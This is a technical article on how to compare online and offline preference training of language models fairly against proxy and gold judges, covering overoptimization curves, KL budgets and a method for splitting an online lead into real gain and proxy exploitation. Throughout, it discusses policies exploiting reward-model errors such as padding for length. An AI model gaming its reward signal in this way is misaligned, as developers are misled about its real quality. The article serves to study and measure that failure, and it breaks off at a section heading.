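# Online and offline preference training against the same judge: how much of the online lead is real quality

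## What is compared: two judges and two ways of training

Preference training is usually the last step in building a conversational language model. The starting model has already learned to continue text and been trained on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training shifts it towards responses that people, or an automatic stand-in for people, prefer to the alternatives. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

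Preference training can be offline or online. In offline training, developers collect pairs of responses once, label the better one in each pair, and train on that fixed set. In online training, the policy generates new responses throughout training, an automatic judge scores them, and the scores guide the next update. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best-known offline method and proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic online one, though DPO also has an online version.

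A natural way to test whether online training produces better text is to give both trained policies the same prompts and have a judge compare the answers. The results are often summarized as a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one policy's response to the other's. The online policy usually wins when the judge is the one that supplied its training signal. This would be expected even if the text had not improved, because online training directly pushes up that judge's score at each step. The online lead (the online policy's score minus the offline policy's) could reflect better writing or skill at exploiting this judge's mistakes. The judge's own score cannot separate the two, so the lead is hard to interpret without knowing which judge measured it.

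### Preference pairs and the judges made from them

The training data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt $x$, two responses, and a label for the better one. The winner is usually written $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. The labels may come from human annotators or from another language model, and some datasets instead compare the votes that two comments received on a public forum such as Reddit, as Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. A pair records which response was better but not by how much.

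Getting from orders to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a hidden score $r$ and the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. A reward model is a neural network that estimates $r$. Developers typically take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train it to minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and a raw reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself. For this reason, Gao, Schulman and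 Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each reward model so that the starting policy's average reward was zero.

A language-model judge does not need this training. It is a general-purpose model that is given both responses and asked which is better. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used such a judge in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. They ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the scores, because these judges can favour a response for its position in the prompt. Rewriting the prompt changes what the judge rewards, without new labels or retraining.

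### The proxy judge and the gold judge

The proxy judge supplies the scores or verdicts used in training. It approximates what the developers care about, with some error. The gold judge represents true quality and is not part of the policy's reward. It can be human raters, an outside test, a known formula or a stronger model. Human labels are expensive in the quantities such studies need, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters to label pairs, then trained smaller proxy models on those labels. The gold model therefore influenced the proxies, but its scores were never used to train the policy. "Gold" describes a judge's role in an experiment, and a model in that role has its own biases.

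Length is a common example of a proxy's error. Suppose annotators chose the longer of two answers more often than not, partly because longer answers often did contain more. A reward model can fit those labels by giving credit for length itself. For example, when a user asks how long to boil an egg, one response might give the times for a soft yolk and a hard one, while another gives the same times after two paragraphs on the history of breakfast. This reward model scores the second response higher. A policy trained against it will drift towards padding, which is an easy way to raise the score but doesn't help the user.

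*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes two usual explanations for such failures. One is a spurious correlation in the reward model, which covers the egg case. The other is that the policy changes during training and starts to write responses unlike any the reward model learned from. The reward model's scores for these responses are extrapolations, and training moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including responses that are overrated.

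Plain noise is enough to open a gap. Gao and colleagues work through the case where the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If one selects responses for a high proxy score, the expected gain in gold score is only the fraction

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

of the gain in proxy score. With equal variances, half of the apparent improvement is real. But in this tidy case the gold score still rises whenever the proxy score does. For it to fall, the errors have to be of a worse kind, for instance ones that grow as the policy moves away from the text on which the reward model trained.

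Overoptimization is the stage at which further training raises the proxy score while the gold score stalls or falls, typically after a period in which both rise. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The proxy–gold gap measures the problem as a policy's gain according to the proxy judge minus its gain according to the gold judge, on a common scale. Offline training can also lead to overoptimization, because a fixed set of labels is an imperfect measure of quality and a policy can fit it too closely.

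### Online training with PPO

PPO needs a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and the standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Writing $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with parameters $\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model, it is, for a prompt $x$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

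The divergence is the average, over responses written by the trained policy, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models are identical. If the starting model chooses evenly among eight answers and the policy always gives the same one of them, the divergence is $\log 8$, about 2.1. It measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, not whether its responses have improved.

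PPO's goal is then a high reward with a charge for drift:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is the proxy judge's score and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. A training step goes like this:

1. The current policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model gives each finished response one number, which PPO credits to the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one).
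3. At every token PPO subtracts the penalty $\beta(\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}})$, so that text the starting model would hardly have written costs more.
4. A second network, the value model, predicts from each partial response how much reward is still to come. The difference between what came and what the value model predicted is the token's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest.

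Then the updated policy writes the next batch. In step 4, PPO also limits the size of each change. It compares the new policy's token probabilities with those of the recent policy that wrote the batch, and removes the benefit of large changes. This limit controls how fast the policy moves, whereas the KL penalty controls how far it ends up from the starting model. Gao and colleagues point out that the limit also slows drift from the starting model, and they ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty ($\beta = 0$). Two papers that both report "PPO" may therefore have limited that drift in quite different ways.

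GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops the value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage by comparing its score with the group's average.

### Offline training with DPO and IPO

DPO starts from the same objective. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the fact that for any reward $r$ the best policy has a known form,

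$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solved for the reward, this gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over every possible response, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. So one can put the policy itself where the reward model used to be and train it on the pairs. Write $s_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ for the policy's shift on a response, which is positive if the policy has made the response more probable than it was under the starting model and negative if less. The loss is then

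$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The loss is averaged over $\mathcal{D}$, the fixed set of pairs, and $\beta$ is the coefficient that penalizes drift in the PPO objective. Minimizing the loss raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, and pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly have the most weight in the update. Training requires no separate reward model and avoids sampling, the slow part of PPO.

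When the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences exactly, DPO and the PPO objective have the same best policy. Any difference between them in practice has to come from conditions this result doesn't account for: a limited number of labels, pairs that cover only a small part of what a model might write, and training that stops before reaching the optimum.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) analyses a problem caused by having a finite number of labels. Suppose 80 people in 100 would choose response A over response B, but the dataset holds only one vote, for A. In the data, A always wins. Bradley–Terry can fit this only with an infinite difference in reward, and the best policy then gives B a probability of zero however large $\beta$ is, so the KL penalty no longer works. The problem is smaller for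 a separately trained reward model because its scores stay finite in practice, and the paper offers this as a reason why PPO may be more robust.

Their remedy is identity preference optimization (IPO). It uses the probability of winning directly, without turning it into an unbounded score, and it arrives at a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

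The constant $\tau$ plays the part that $\beta$ plays in DPO, and a larger value again keeps the policy closer to the starting model. The difference between the two shifts now has a target, $1/(2\tau)$, and overshooting costs as much as falling short. With $\tau = 0.5$ the target is 1, so the odds of the winner against the loser should grow by a factor of about 2.7 over the starting model, and no further. The 2 is there because the derivation counts every pair in both orders. One order sets a target of $1/\tau$, the other a target of 0, and the best compromise lies halfway. (Notation varies between papers. Guo and colleagues write $\beta$ in both losses.)

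### Online DPO: the same loss on fresh samples

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but replaces the fixed dataset with pairs generated during training. In Guo and colleagues' version, each step draws a prompt, has the current policy write two responses, asks a language-model judge which is better, and applies the DPO update to that pair. The update treats the responses and the verdict as given, like examples from a dataset. The same change works for IPO.

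PPO and offline DPO differ in their loss, in whether they use a value model, and in where the responses come from, so a difference in their results could have several causes. There is also no obvious way to run PPO offline, as Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They instead used IPO for both online and offline training, with the same loss and hyperparameters, and changed only the source of the responses.

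Two other things can still change along with the sampling. The first is the judge. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, the online arm learned from a language model's verdicts and the offline arm from human labels collected beforehand. The second, which is harder to notice, is the policy that IPO training aims for. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the objective behind IPO's loss as the probability that the policy's response beats one drawn from a sampling distribution $\mu$, minus the KL penalty. Offline, $\mu$ is whatever produced the dataset, while online it is the policy itself. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the best policy as an explicit function of the preferences, the starting model and $\mu$, so a change of sampling can change the best policy even though the formula for the loss stays the same. In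 theory, DPO avoids this if Bradley–Terry holds exactly and every response has some chance of appearing in the data.

It is also not obvious that online training should give better text. In most reinforcement learning, the agent collects true rewards as it goes, so fresh experience clearly helps. Tang and colleagues point out that in preference training, the reward model learned from the same pairs that the offline policy trains on. Fresh samples therefore add only the reward model's predictions about unlabelled responses, not new evidence about what people want. If those predictions are good, the online policy can learn something real from them, but if they are bad, it learns their errors. A language-model judge complicates this because its judgments draw on its own training and may reflect knowledge and biases that are absent from the pairs.

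## Setting up a fair comparison

The two policies in a comparison often differ in their judge and in how strongly they were trained, as well as in the source of their training responses. A difference in judge or training strength can produce a lead by itself.

### Three ways to share a judge

Policies described as trained on the same preferences can come from quite different experiments. Suppose a team has 50,000 response pairs with gold labels and wants to compare offline DPO with an online method.

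One option is to share the gold labels. The offline policy trains directly on the 50,000 pairs, and the online policy trains on scores from a reward model fitted to the same pairs. Tang and colleagues set up their comparison this way. The design suits a developer who already has labels and wants to know how best to use them, because both arms start from the same evidence about the gold judge's preferences. But only the online arm picks up the reward model's errors. If the gold labels favour long answers, both policies will learn to write them. If the reward model overrates answers that end with an offer of further help, only the online policy is rewarded for producing them, and the proxy judge will put it ahead partly for that quirk. In this design, a lead measured by the proxy therefore reveals little about quality, and the comparison has to rely on the gold score.

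Another option is to train both arms against the same proxy reward model. The proxy labels a fixed set of response pairs, and the offline policy trains on those labels instead of the gold ones. If both arms also use the same loss, the remaining difference comes from sampling (including, for IPO, the change in target that a change in sampling causes, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* explains). The proxy's errors still affect the two arms differently, which is part of what the experiment is meant to measure. The offline policy learns only from errors on responses in the dataset, while the online policy can move towards any response that the proxy overrates, including kinds of response that the dataset lacks.

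When online and offline training share the proxy reward model, the pairs it labels should be new to it, because a model that has trained on a pair tends to reproduce that pair's label. If the team has the reward model relabel its own training data, it will mostly return the gold labels, and the experiment will unintentionally become the shared-label design.

The team also has to decide how to turn scores into labels. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, dealt with this when they ran DPO online with a reward model. They drew the winner at random, with $y_1$ winning with the Bradley–Terry probability $p = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. They also noted that one can skip the draw and put the known probability into the loss. Writing $\Delta = s_\theta(y_1) - s_\theta(y_2)$ for the difference between the policy's shifts on the two responses, the loss for a pair is then

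$$-\,p \log \sigma(\beta \Delta) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\beta \Delta)$$

The expected DPO loss is smallest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = p$, that is, when $\Delta = (r_1 - r_2)/\beta$. The best policy under the PPO objective has the same $\Delta$, so with probabilistic labels, offline DPO and PPO have the same optimal policy in theory. If the team always marks the higher score as the winner, a response that leads by 0.01 gets the same label as one that leads by 5. Then $p$ is always 0 or 1, and no finite $\Delta$ minimizes the DPO loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO to address this problem.

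Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt has no effect on labels or on online DPO, but Wu and colleagues prove that it can change PPO's updates. The value model starts from the same initialization with or without the constant, so it has to learn the constant during training. Two reward models that imply the same preferences can therefore give different PPO results. One remedy is to compute, before training, the average score of a few of the starting model's responses to each prompt, and subtract it from all scores for that prompt.

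The last option is to leave the offline arm with older labels, often from people, and give the online arm a live judge, as Guo and colleagues did for online AI feedback. A lead then shows that the newer procedure as a whole beat the older one, but not that sampling was responsible, since the live judge may be better than the old labels or agree more with the model that does the final evaluation. Separating the two effects takes one extra training run, in which the live judge labels the old pairs and a third policy trains on them offline. Suppose that a gold judge prefers the original offline policy to the starting model on 60% of prompts, the relabelled offline policy on 66%, and the online policy on 70%. Of the 10-point lead, 6 points came with the change of judge and 4 with the change of sampling. The split is only approximate, because a judge may be more useful on fresh samples than on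 old pairs.

### How quality rises and falls during training

Even with the judge fixed, the result depends on how far each policy has been trained. The standard account is a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues, which tracked both the proxy score and the gold score during optimization.

Their gold judge was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project for training GPT-3 to follow instructions. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the winner. The researchers held back a tenth of these pairs and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They rescaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

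They used two kinds of optimization. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which involves no training: the starting model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score is kept as the answer. This procedure amounts to a new policy, and its KL divergence from the starting model has an exact formula. Rank the starting model's possible responses by proxy score, and let $u$ be the fraction that score lower than a given response. Best-of-$n$ is $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely to give that response as the starting model is. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the responses that best-of-$n$ gives yields

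$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of about 5.9, and the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, and two simple curves described the pattern. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence and $R(d)$ as the gain in gold score over the starting model, they are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

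The researchers fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each method. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the coefficient that penalizes drift in PPO and DPO. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at the start, and $\beta$ sets how fast the improvement wears off. Gao and colleagues connect them with two kinds of proxy error. Ordinary noise makes $\alpha$ smaller than the slope of the proxy score. Responses unlike the proxy's training data cause most of $\beta$, and so most of the eventual fall in quality.

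The peak for reinforcement learning follows from setting the derivative to zero:

$$R_{\text{RL}}'(d) = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

The second derivative is $-\beta/d$, which is negative, so this is a maximum. Putting $d^*$ back into the curve gives a peak gain of $\beta d^*$. The gain returns to zero at $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta)$, which is $e$ times as far out, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. (For best-of-$n$ the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$.)

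With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold gain peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is about 7.4. A run with the same method and judge gains only 1.17 if it stops at a divergence of 2, and 0.49 if it continues to 40. A paper that stops its online arm at 7.4 and lets its offline arm run to 40 will therefore report a large online lead even if both arms lie on the same curve.

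The position and height of the peak depend on the proxy's quality. For PPO, Gao and colleagues could use a single value of $\alpha$ for all proxy sizes, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to about 20 and raises the peak gain to 1.79. A stopping point chosen for one reward model is therefore unlikely to suit another. Changing the size of the policy mattered less than they expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with higher gold scores and gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same.

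The researchers chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fit when they later ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$. The RL curve has weaker support near the start, where its slope is infinite, and the researchers say it probably doesn't hold there. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

Like any study that uses a model in place of people, the experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. The gold and proxy models all had the GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated, in which case the synthetic results might not carry over to real labels. Because the models date from 2022, the shape of the curve is a better guide to current practice than the fitted values.

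One further result bears on what counts as a fair online arm. In some online procedures, developers collect fresh gold labels during training and use them to retrain the reward model. If they do this $k$ times at even distances, each stage covers $d/k$, and adding up the stages gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

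On this reasoning, retraining adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold gain. The derivation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from stage to stage and that distances add up, and Gao and colleagues left testing the derivation to later work. The result still gives a reason to expect an online arm with fresh gold labels to beat one with a fixed proxy, and the extra gain would come from new information about quality. Mixing the two kinds of online arm would make the lead very hard to interpret.

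### Offline training also has to stop in time

Offline training has no separate reward model to exploit, but the 2024 study of overoptimization by Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall there. They used Pythia, an open family of language models, in sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained them to summarize Reddit posts on 92,000 labelled pairs. They compared DPO, IPO and a third offline loss called SLiC, which is

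$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max\big(0,\; 1 - \beta\,[\,s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

SLiC pushes the winner and loser apart until the difference reaches a set margin, after which the pair no longer affects training. The researchers trained every combination of loss and model size with seven values of $\beta$, the coefficient that controls drift, and saved four checkpoints during training. GPT-4 Turbo, the gold judge, compared each policy's summaries with those in the dataset.

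With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policies drifted further from the starting model. Many of the largest models did best after a quarter of an epoch (an epoch is one pass through the data), then got worse over the rest of it while the KL divergence kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter models drifted furthest and deteriorated almost at once. IPO held up better than DPO and SLiC, and with the largest model it showed little or no overoptimization. DPO and SLiC showed a similar pattern with a different model, Gemma2-2b, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The win rate still rose and then fell after a correction for length, so padding can't be the whole explanation.

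The RL curve from the 2022 study fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ curve, fitted about equally well. The offline results support a rise followed by a fall in win rate, but they don't favour the RL curve over the quadratic in $d$.

Developers can't rely on the training loss to decide when to stop training. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy at telling preferred responses from rejected ones was clearly related to the quality of its summaries. Rafailov and colleagues explain this by showing how little the loss constrains the policy. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the dataset contains one annotator who preferred A to B and another who preferred B to A. If the starting model treats A and B alike, a policy that gives each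 of them half the probability minimizes the DPO loss. So does a policy that gives A and B equal but very small probabilities and puts nearly everything on C, which no annotator judged. The loss depends only on how A compares with B, and real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the responses a model could write.

The evidence for the hump is stronger than the evidence for the exact position of each peak. Rafailov and colleagues ran each configuration only once, because of cost, and scored it on 256 held-out prompts. The choice of prompts alone gives a win rate near 50% a margin of error of about ±6 percentage points. That much noise could easily change which checkpoint looks best, but it is a much less plausible explanation for a hump that recurs across losses, model sizes and datasets. Part of the decline could also be drift away from the kind of summaries GPT-4 prefers, since the gold judge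 was itself a language model.

One epoch of DPO is not a neutral baseline for online training. If the offline arm peaks a quarter of the way through the epoch but is evaluated at the end, while the researchers pick the online arm's best checkpoint, the online arm gains a lead from checkpoint selection rather than from sampling.

### Why equal KL is not equal pressure

An obvious way to match the two arms is to compare them at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and Tang and colleagues treat KL as a budget for both arms. This is much better than comparing them at the same number of steps, but it has its own problems.

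Setting the same $\beta$ in both arms does not produce the same drift. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that how strongly an offline loss holds the policy back depends on the shape of the loss. The IPO and SLiC losses stop pushing a pair of responses apart beyond some point, while DPO's keeps pushing. In the paper's experiments, the losses reached similar trade-offs between drift and performance, but their best settings could differ significantly. The paper also shows that the restraint in an offline loss is generally different from a KL penalty, since it acts on the responses in the dataset, whereas PPO's penalty applies to whatever the policy now writes. In the example with responses A, B and C, a KL penalty would discourage the move to C and the offline loss would not. The meaning of $\beta$ also varies between papers. In *How Sampling Shapes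 LLM Alignment*, the penalty is multiplied by $1/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ means a weaker hold on the policy, the reverse of its meaning in the DPO paper.

So one has to measure KL rather than infer it from the settings. The usual estimate, described in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses text sampled from the trained policy. Averaging the shift $s_\theta$ over the winning responses in the dataset gives a different quantity. If the starting model has been through supervised fine-tuning on those winners, as is common, this average is roughly the negative of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the policy, as Rafailov and colleagues point out. Papers also differ in whether they report KL per response or per token, which matters when one policy writes longer answers.

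Even a correct KL measurement can mislead, because a policy can drift without changing its score. If the starting model uses British spelling in half its answers and the policy uses it in all of them, with nothing else changed, the KL divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.69, and no judge would score the answers differently. Another policy might drift by the same amount by learning to avoid a common factual mistake.

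Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-$n$ to reach the same proxy score. Best-of-$n$ picks from the starting model's own samples, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Each PPO update builds on the last, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Both the improvement and the later decline therefore came at higher KL under PPO. They conclude that KL is a good scale for following one method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

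They found that plotting the gold score against the proxy score made the two methods look more alike. PPO had a larger proxy–gold gap early on but reached a higher peak gold score. For online and offline training, this second plot is most useful when both arms share the proxy. When the arms share only gold labels, the offline policy has not been optimizing the proxy score, so a low proxy score doesn't mean that it has trained less.

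Online DPO and PPO also differ from each other, though both train on fresh samples. Wu and colleagues trained 1- and 6-billion-parameter policies on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the proxy. They measured the reward and KL divergence of each method and reported the checkpoints with the highest proxy reward:

| Policy | Proxy reward | KL per response | KL per token | Average length in tokens |
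|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −1.195 | 0 | 0 | 113 |
| PPO | −0.613 | 7.02 | 0.06 | 109 |
| Online DPO | −0.298 | 12.01 | 0.14 | 89 |
| P3O | −0.302 | 9.83 | 0.12 | 80 |

P3O, the method Wu and colleagues propose, is online like PPO, but each update depends on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Online DPO ended with a higher reward than PPO and a much higher divergence, and the researchers describe it as less KL-efficient. In the table, online DPO gained 0.075 in reward per unit of KL and PPO gained 0.083. Dividing by the square root of KL, the distance used in the 2022 curves, reverses the order, with 0.26 for online DPO and 0.22 for PPO. Two endpoints can't settle which method is more efficient, because reward does not grow in a straight line and the ranking depends on the scale.

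The comparison of online DPO with P3O is cleaner, since their proxy rewards are almost equal. Online DPO won 49.5% of direct comparisons when judged by the proxy, but only 45.4% when judged by GPT-4. Extra drift at the same proxy score seems to have done some harm. However, the difference is about 4 points and comes from one experiment by researchers who were presenting P3O as the better method.

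Tightening the KL penalty does not avoid these problems. In the 2022 experiments, a penalty raised the proxy score that PPO reached at a given divergence but made no measurable difference to the gold score. Its effect on gold quality was much like that of stopping early. An online arm with a penalty can therefore look better on the proxy at matched KL without a measurable gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty result could be sensitive to their settings. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), a theoretical paper, argues that PPO and DPO, which both rely on KL regularization, generally learn less from a given amount of data than they could because of overoptimization.

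### Reporting curves and tuned peaks

Since neither equal steps nor equal KL guarantees equal optimization pressure, researchers should save checkpoints throughout training for each arm, across a range of settings, and plot the gold score against KL and, separately, against the proxy score. If the online curve lies above the offline curve at every KL value and has a higher peak, the choice of stopping point can't explain the lead. If the curves cross, online training is better only over part of the range.

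When a single figure is necessary, the best choice is the difference between the two arms' peaks after equal tuning. Picking each peak by its measured score biases it upward, though, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Suppose 30 checkpoints all have the same true win rate, around 50%, and each is scored on its own 256 prompts. The highest score will be about 6 points too high on average. An arm with 30 checkpoints gains more from this bias than an arm with 5. Choosing checkpoints on one set of prompts and scoring the winners on another removes it.

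Peaks chosen by the gold judge show what each method can achieve when someone knows exactly when to stop. Developers usually don't have a gold judge running during training, so it is also worth reporting where each arm would have ended under a rule they could follow, such as stopping at a fixed KL divergence chosen beforehand. An online method with a high peak and a steep fall could lead when compared at the peak but trail under the fixed rule.

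The following points cover the rest of the set-up:

1. Start every arm from the same supervised fine-tuned model, and measure drift from that model.

2. Use the same training prompts, and state whether the arms match in prompts or in responses. Wu and colleagues doubled PPO's batch so that every method trained on the same number of responses, which meant that the pairwise methods trained on half as many prompts.

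3. Give each arm the same budget of gold labels, and count the labels that trained the proxy as part of the online arm's share. Count distinct labels, because repetition is a poor substitute. In the 2022 experiments, proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Going through the same data four times brought no improvement, while four times as much data brought a substantial one. If the online arm retrains its proxy on fresh gold labels, treat it as a separate arm.

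4. When both arms share the proxy, have it label about as many fixed pairs as it will judge for the online arm. Otherwise the lead partly reflects the number of verdicts.

5. Spend equal effort on tuning, with the range of settings chosen separately for each method. Published comparisons are often uneven here, in either direction. Tang and colleagues pooled results from many settings for the offline arm and used one fixed setting for the online arm, which would tend to understate an online lead. Wu and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for PPO and reused it for online DPO. PPO has more settings to get wrong than DPO, so a weak PPO arm may only be a badly tuned one.

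6. Repeat each main configuration with several random seeds, and show the spread. A lead smaller than the usual difference between two runs of the same method is not evidence of anything.

7. Keep three separate sets of prompts, for training, for choosing checkpoints and for the final test. The final set should be large: with a win rate near 50%, 1,000 prompts give a margin of error of about 3 points either way, and 2,500 give about 2.

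8. Generate the test responses with the same temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is) and the same length limit, and report the average length for each arm. In the table above, online DPO's answers were about a fifth shorter than PPO's, so a judge with a taste for long or short answers could favour one of them for that alone.

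## Separating real gains from exploitation of the proxy

Four numbers are enough to split the online lead: each policy's gain over the starting model according to the proxy judge, and the same two gains according to the gold judge. Write $P$ for a gain by the proxy and $G$ for a gain by the gold judge. Then

$$\underbrace{P_{\text{on}} - P_{\text{off}}}_{\text{proxy lead}} = \underbrace{G_{\text{on}} - G_{\text{off}}}_{\text{gold lead}} + \underbrace{(P_{\text{on}} - G_{\text{on}}) - (P_{\text{off}} - G_{\text{off}})}_{\text{surplus}}$$

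The online policy's lead on the proxy judge equals its lead on the gold judge plus a surplus. The gold lead is real improvement by the gold judge's standard. The surplus is the online policy's proxy–gold gap minus the offline policy's, and it counts as improvement only under the proxy judge. This equation holds for any four scores, so it is only as informative as the gold judge and the scale behind them. A surplus of zero doesn't show that the proxy is accurate, because both policies could be exploiting it equally.

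Subtracting gold scores from proxy scores requires a common scale. Wahi (2026) warns in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the gap between them depends on the proxy's units and zero point. The zero point is easier to fix than the units. Measuring gains over the starting model subtracts the gap that model already had, so a proxy that rates every response 2 points too high adds nothing to the surplus.

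### A worked example

Percentages are a poor scale for this, since a rise in win rate from 50% to 60% takes a much smaller change in quality than a rise from 85% to 95%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a win rate $w$, or $\log\frac{w}{1-w}$, equals the difference between the two sides' hidden scores, so log-odds add and subtract as scores do. The win rates below are invented, and all are against the starting model:

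| Policy | Proxy win rate | Log-odds | Gold win rate | Log-odds | Proxy–gold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 65% | 0.62 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Online | 85% | 1.73 | 68% | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Online lead | | 1.12 | | 0.35 | 0.77 |

The leads are calculated from unrounded values. The proxy lead of 1.12 splits into a gold lead of 0.35 and a surplus of 0.77, so about 31% of the lead is real. If training continues and the online policy reaches 92% by the proxy and 55% by the gold judge, the proxy lead grows to 1.82, its largest yet, but the gold lead falls to about −0.20, which means the online policy has become worse than the offline one.

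The 31% depends on the scale. In percentage points, the first checkpoint leads by 20 under the proxy and by 8 under the gold judge, which would make 40% of the lead real. Such a share is ambiguous unless its scale is stated.

Log-odds of an average win rate are also only approximately additive, because some prompts are easier to improve on than others. Comparing the two policies directly is a useful check. If the log-odds add up, the proxy should prefer the online response to the offline one on about 75% of prompts, and the gold judge should prefer it on about 59%. If the direct results are far from these figures, averaging the judges' scores, where available, is safer than working from win rates.

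The opponent can be a model other than the starting one, because a common opponent's score cancels from both leads. Tang and colleagues measured every policy against a fixed policy they had trained online with the gold judge. An opponent that nearly always wins or loses is a bad choice, though, because small errors in a win rate near 0% or 100% become large errors in log-odds.

### What the surplus contains, and how to calibrate it

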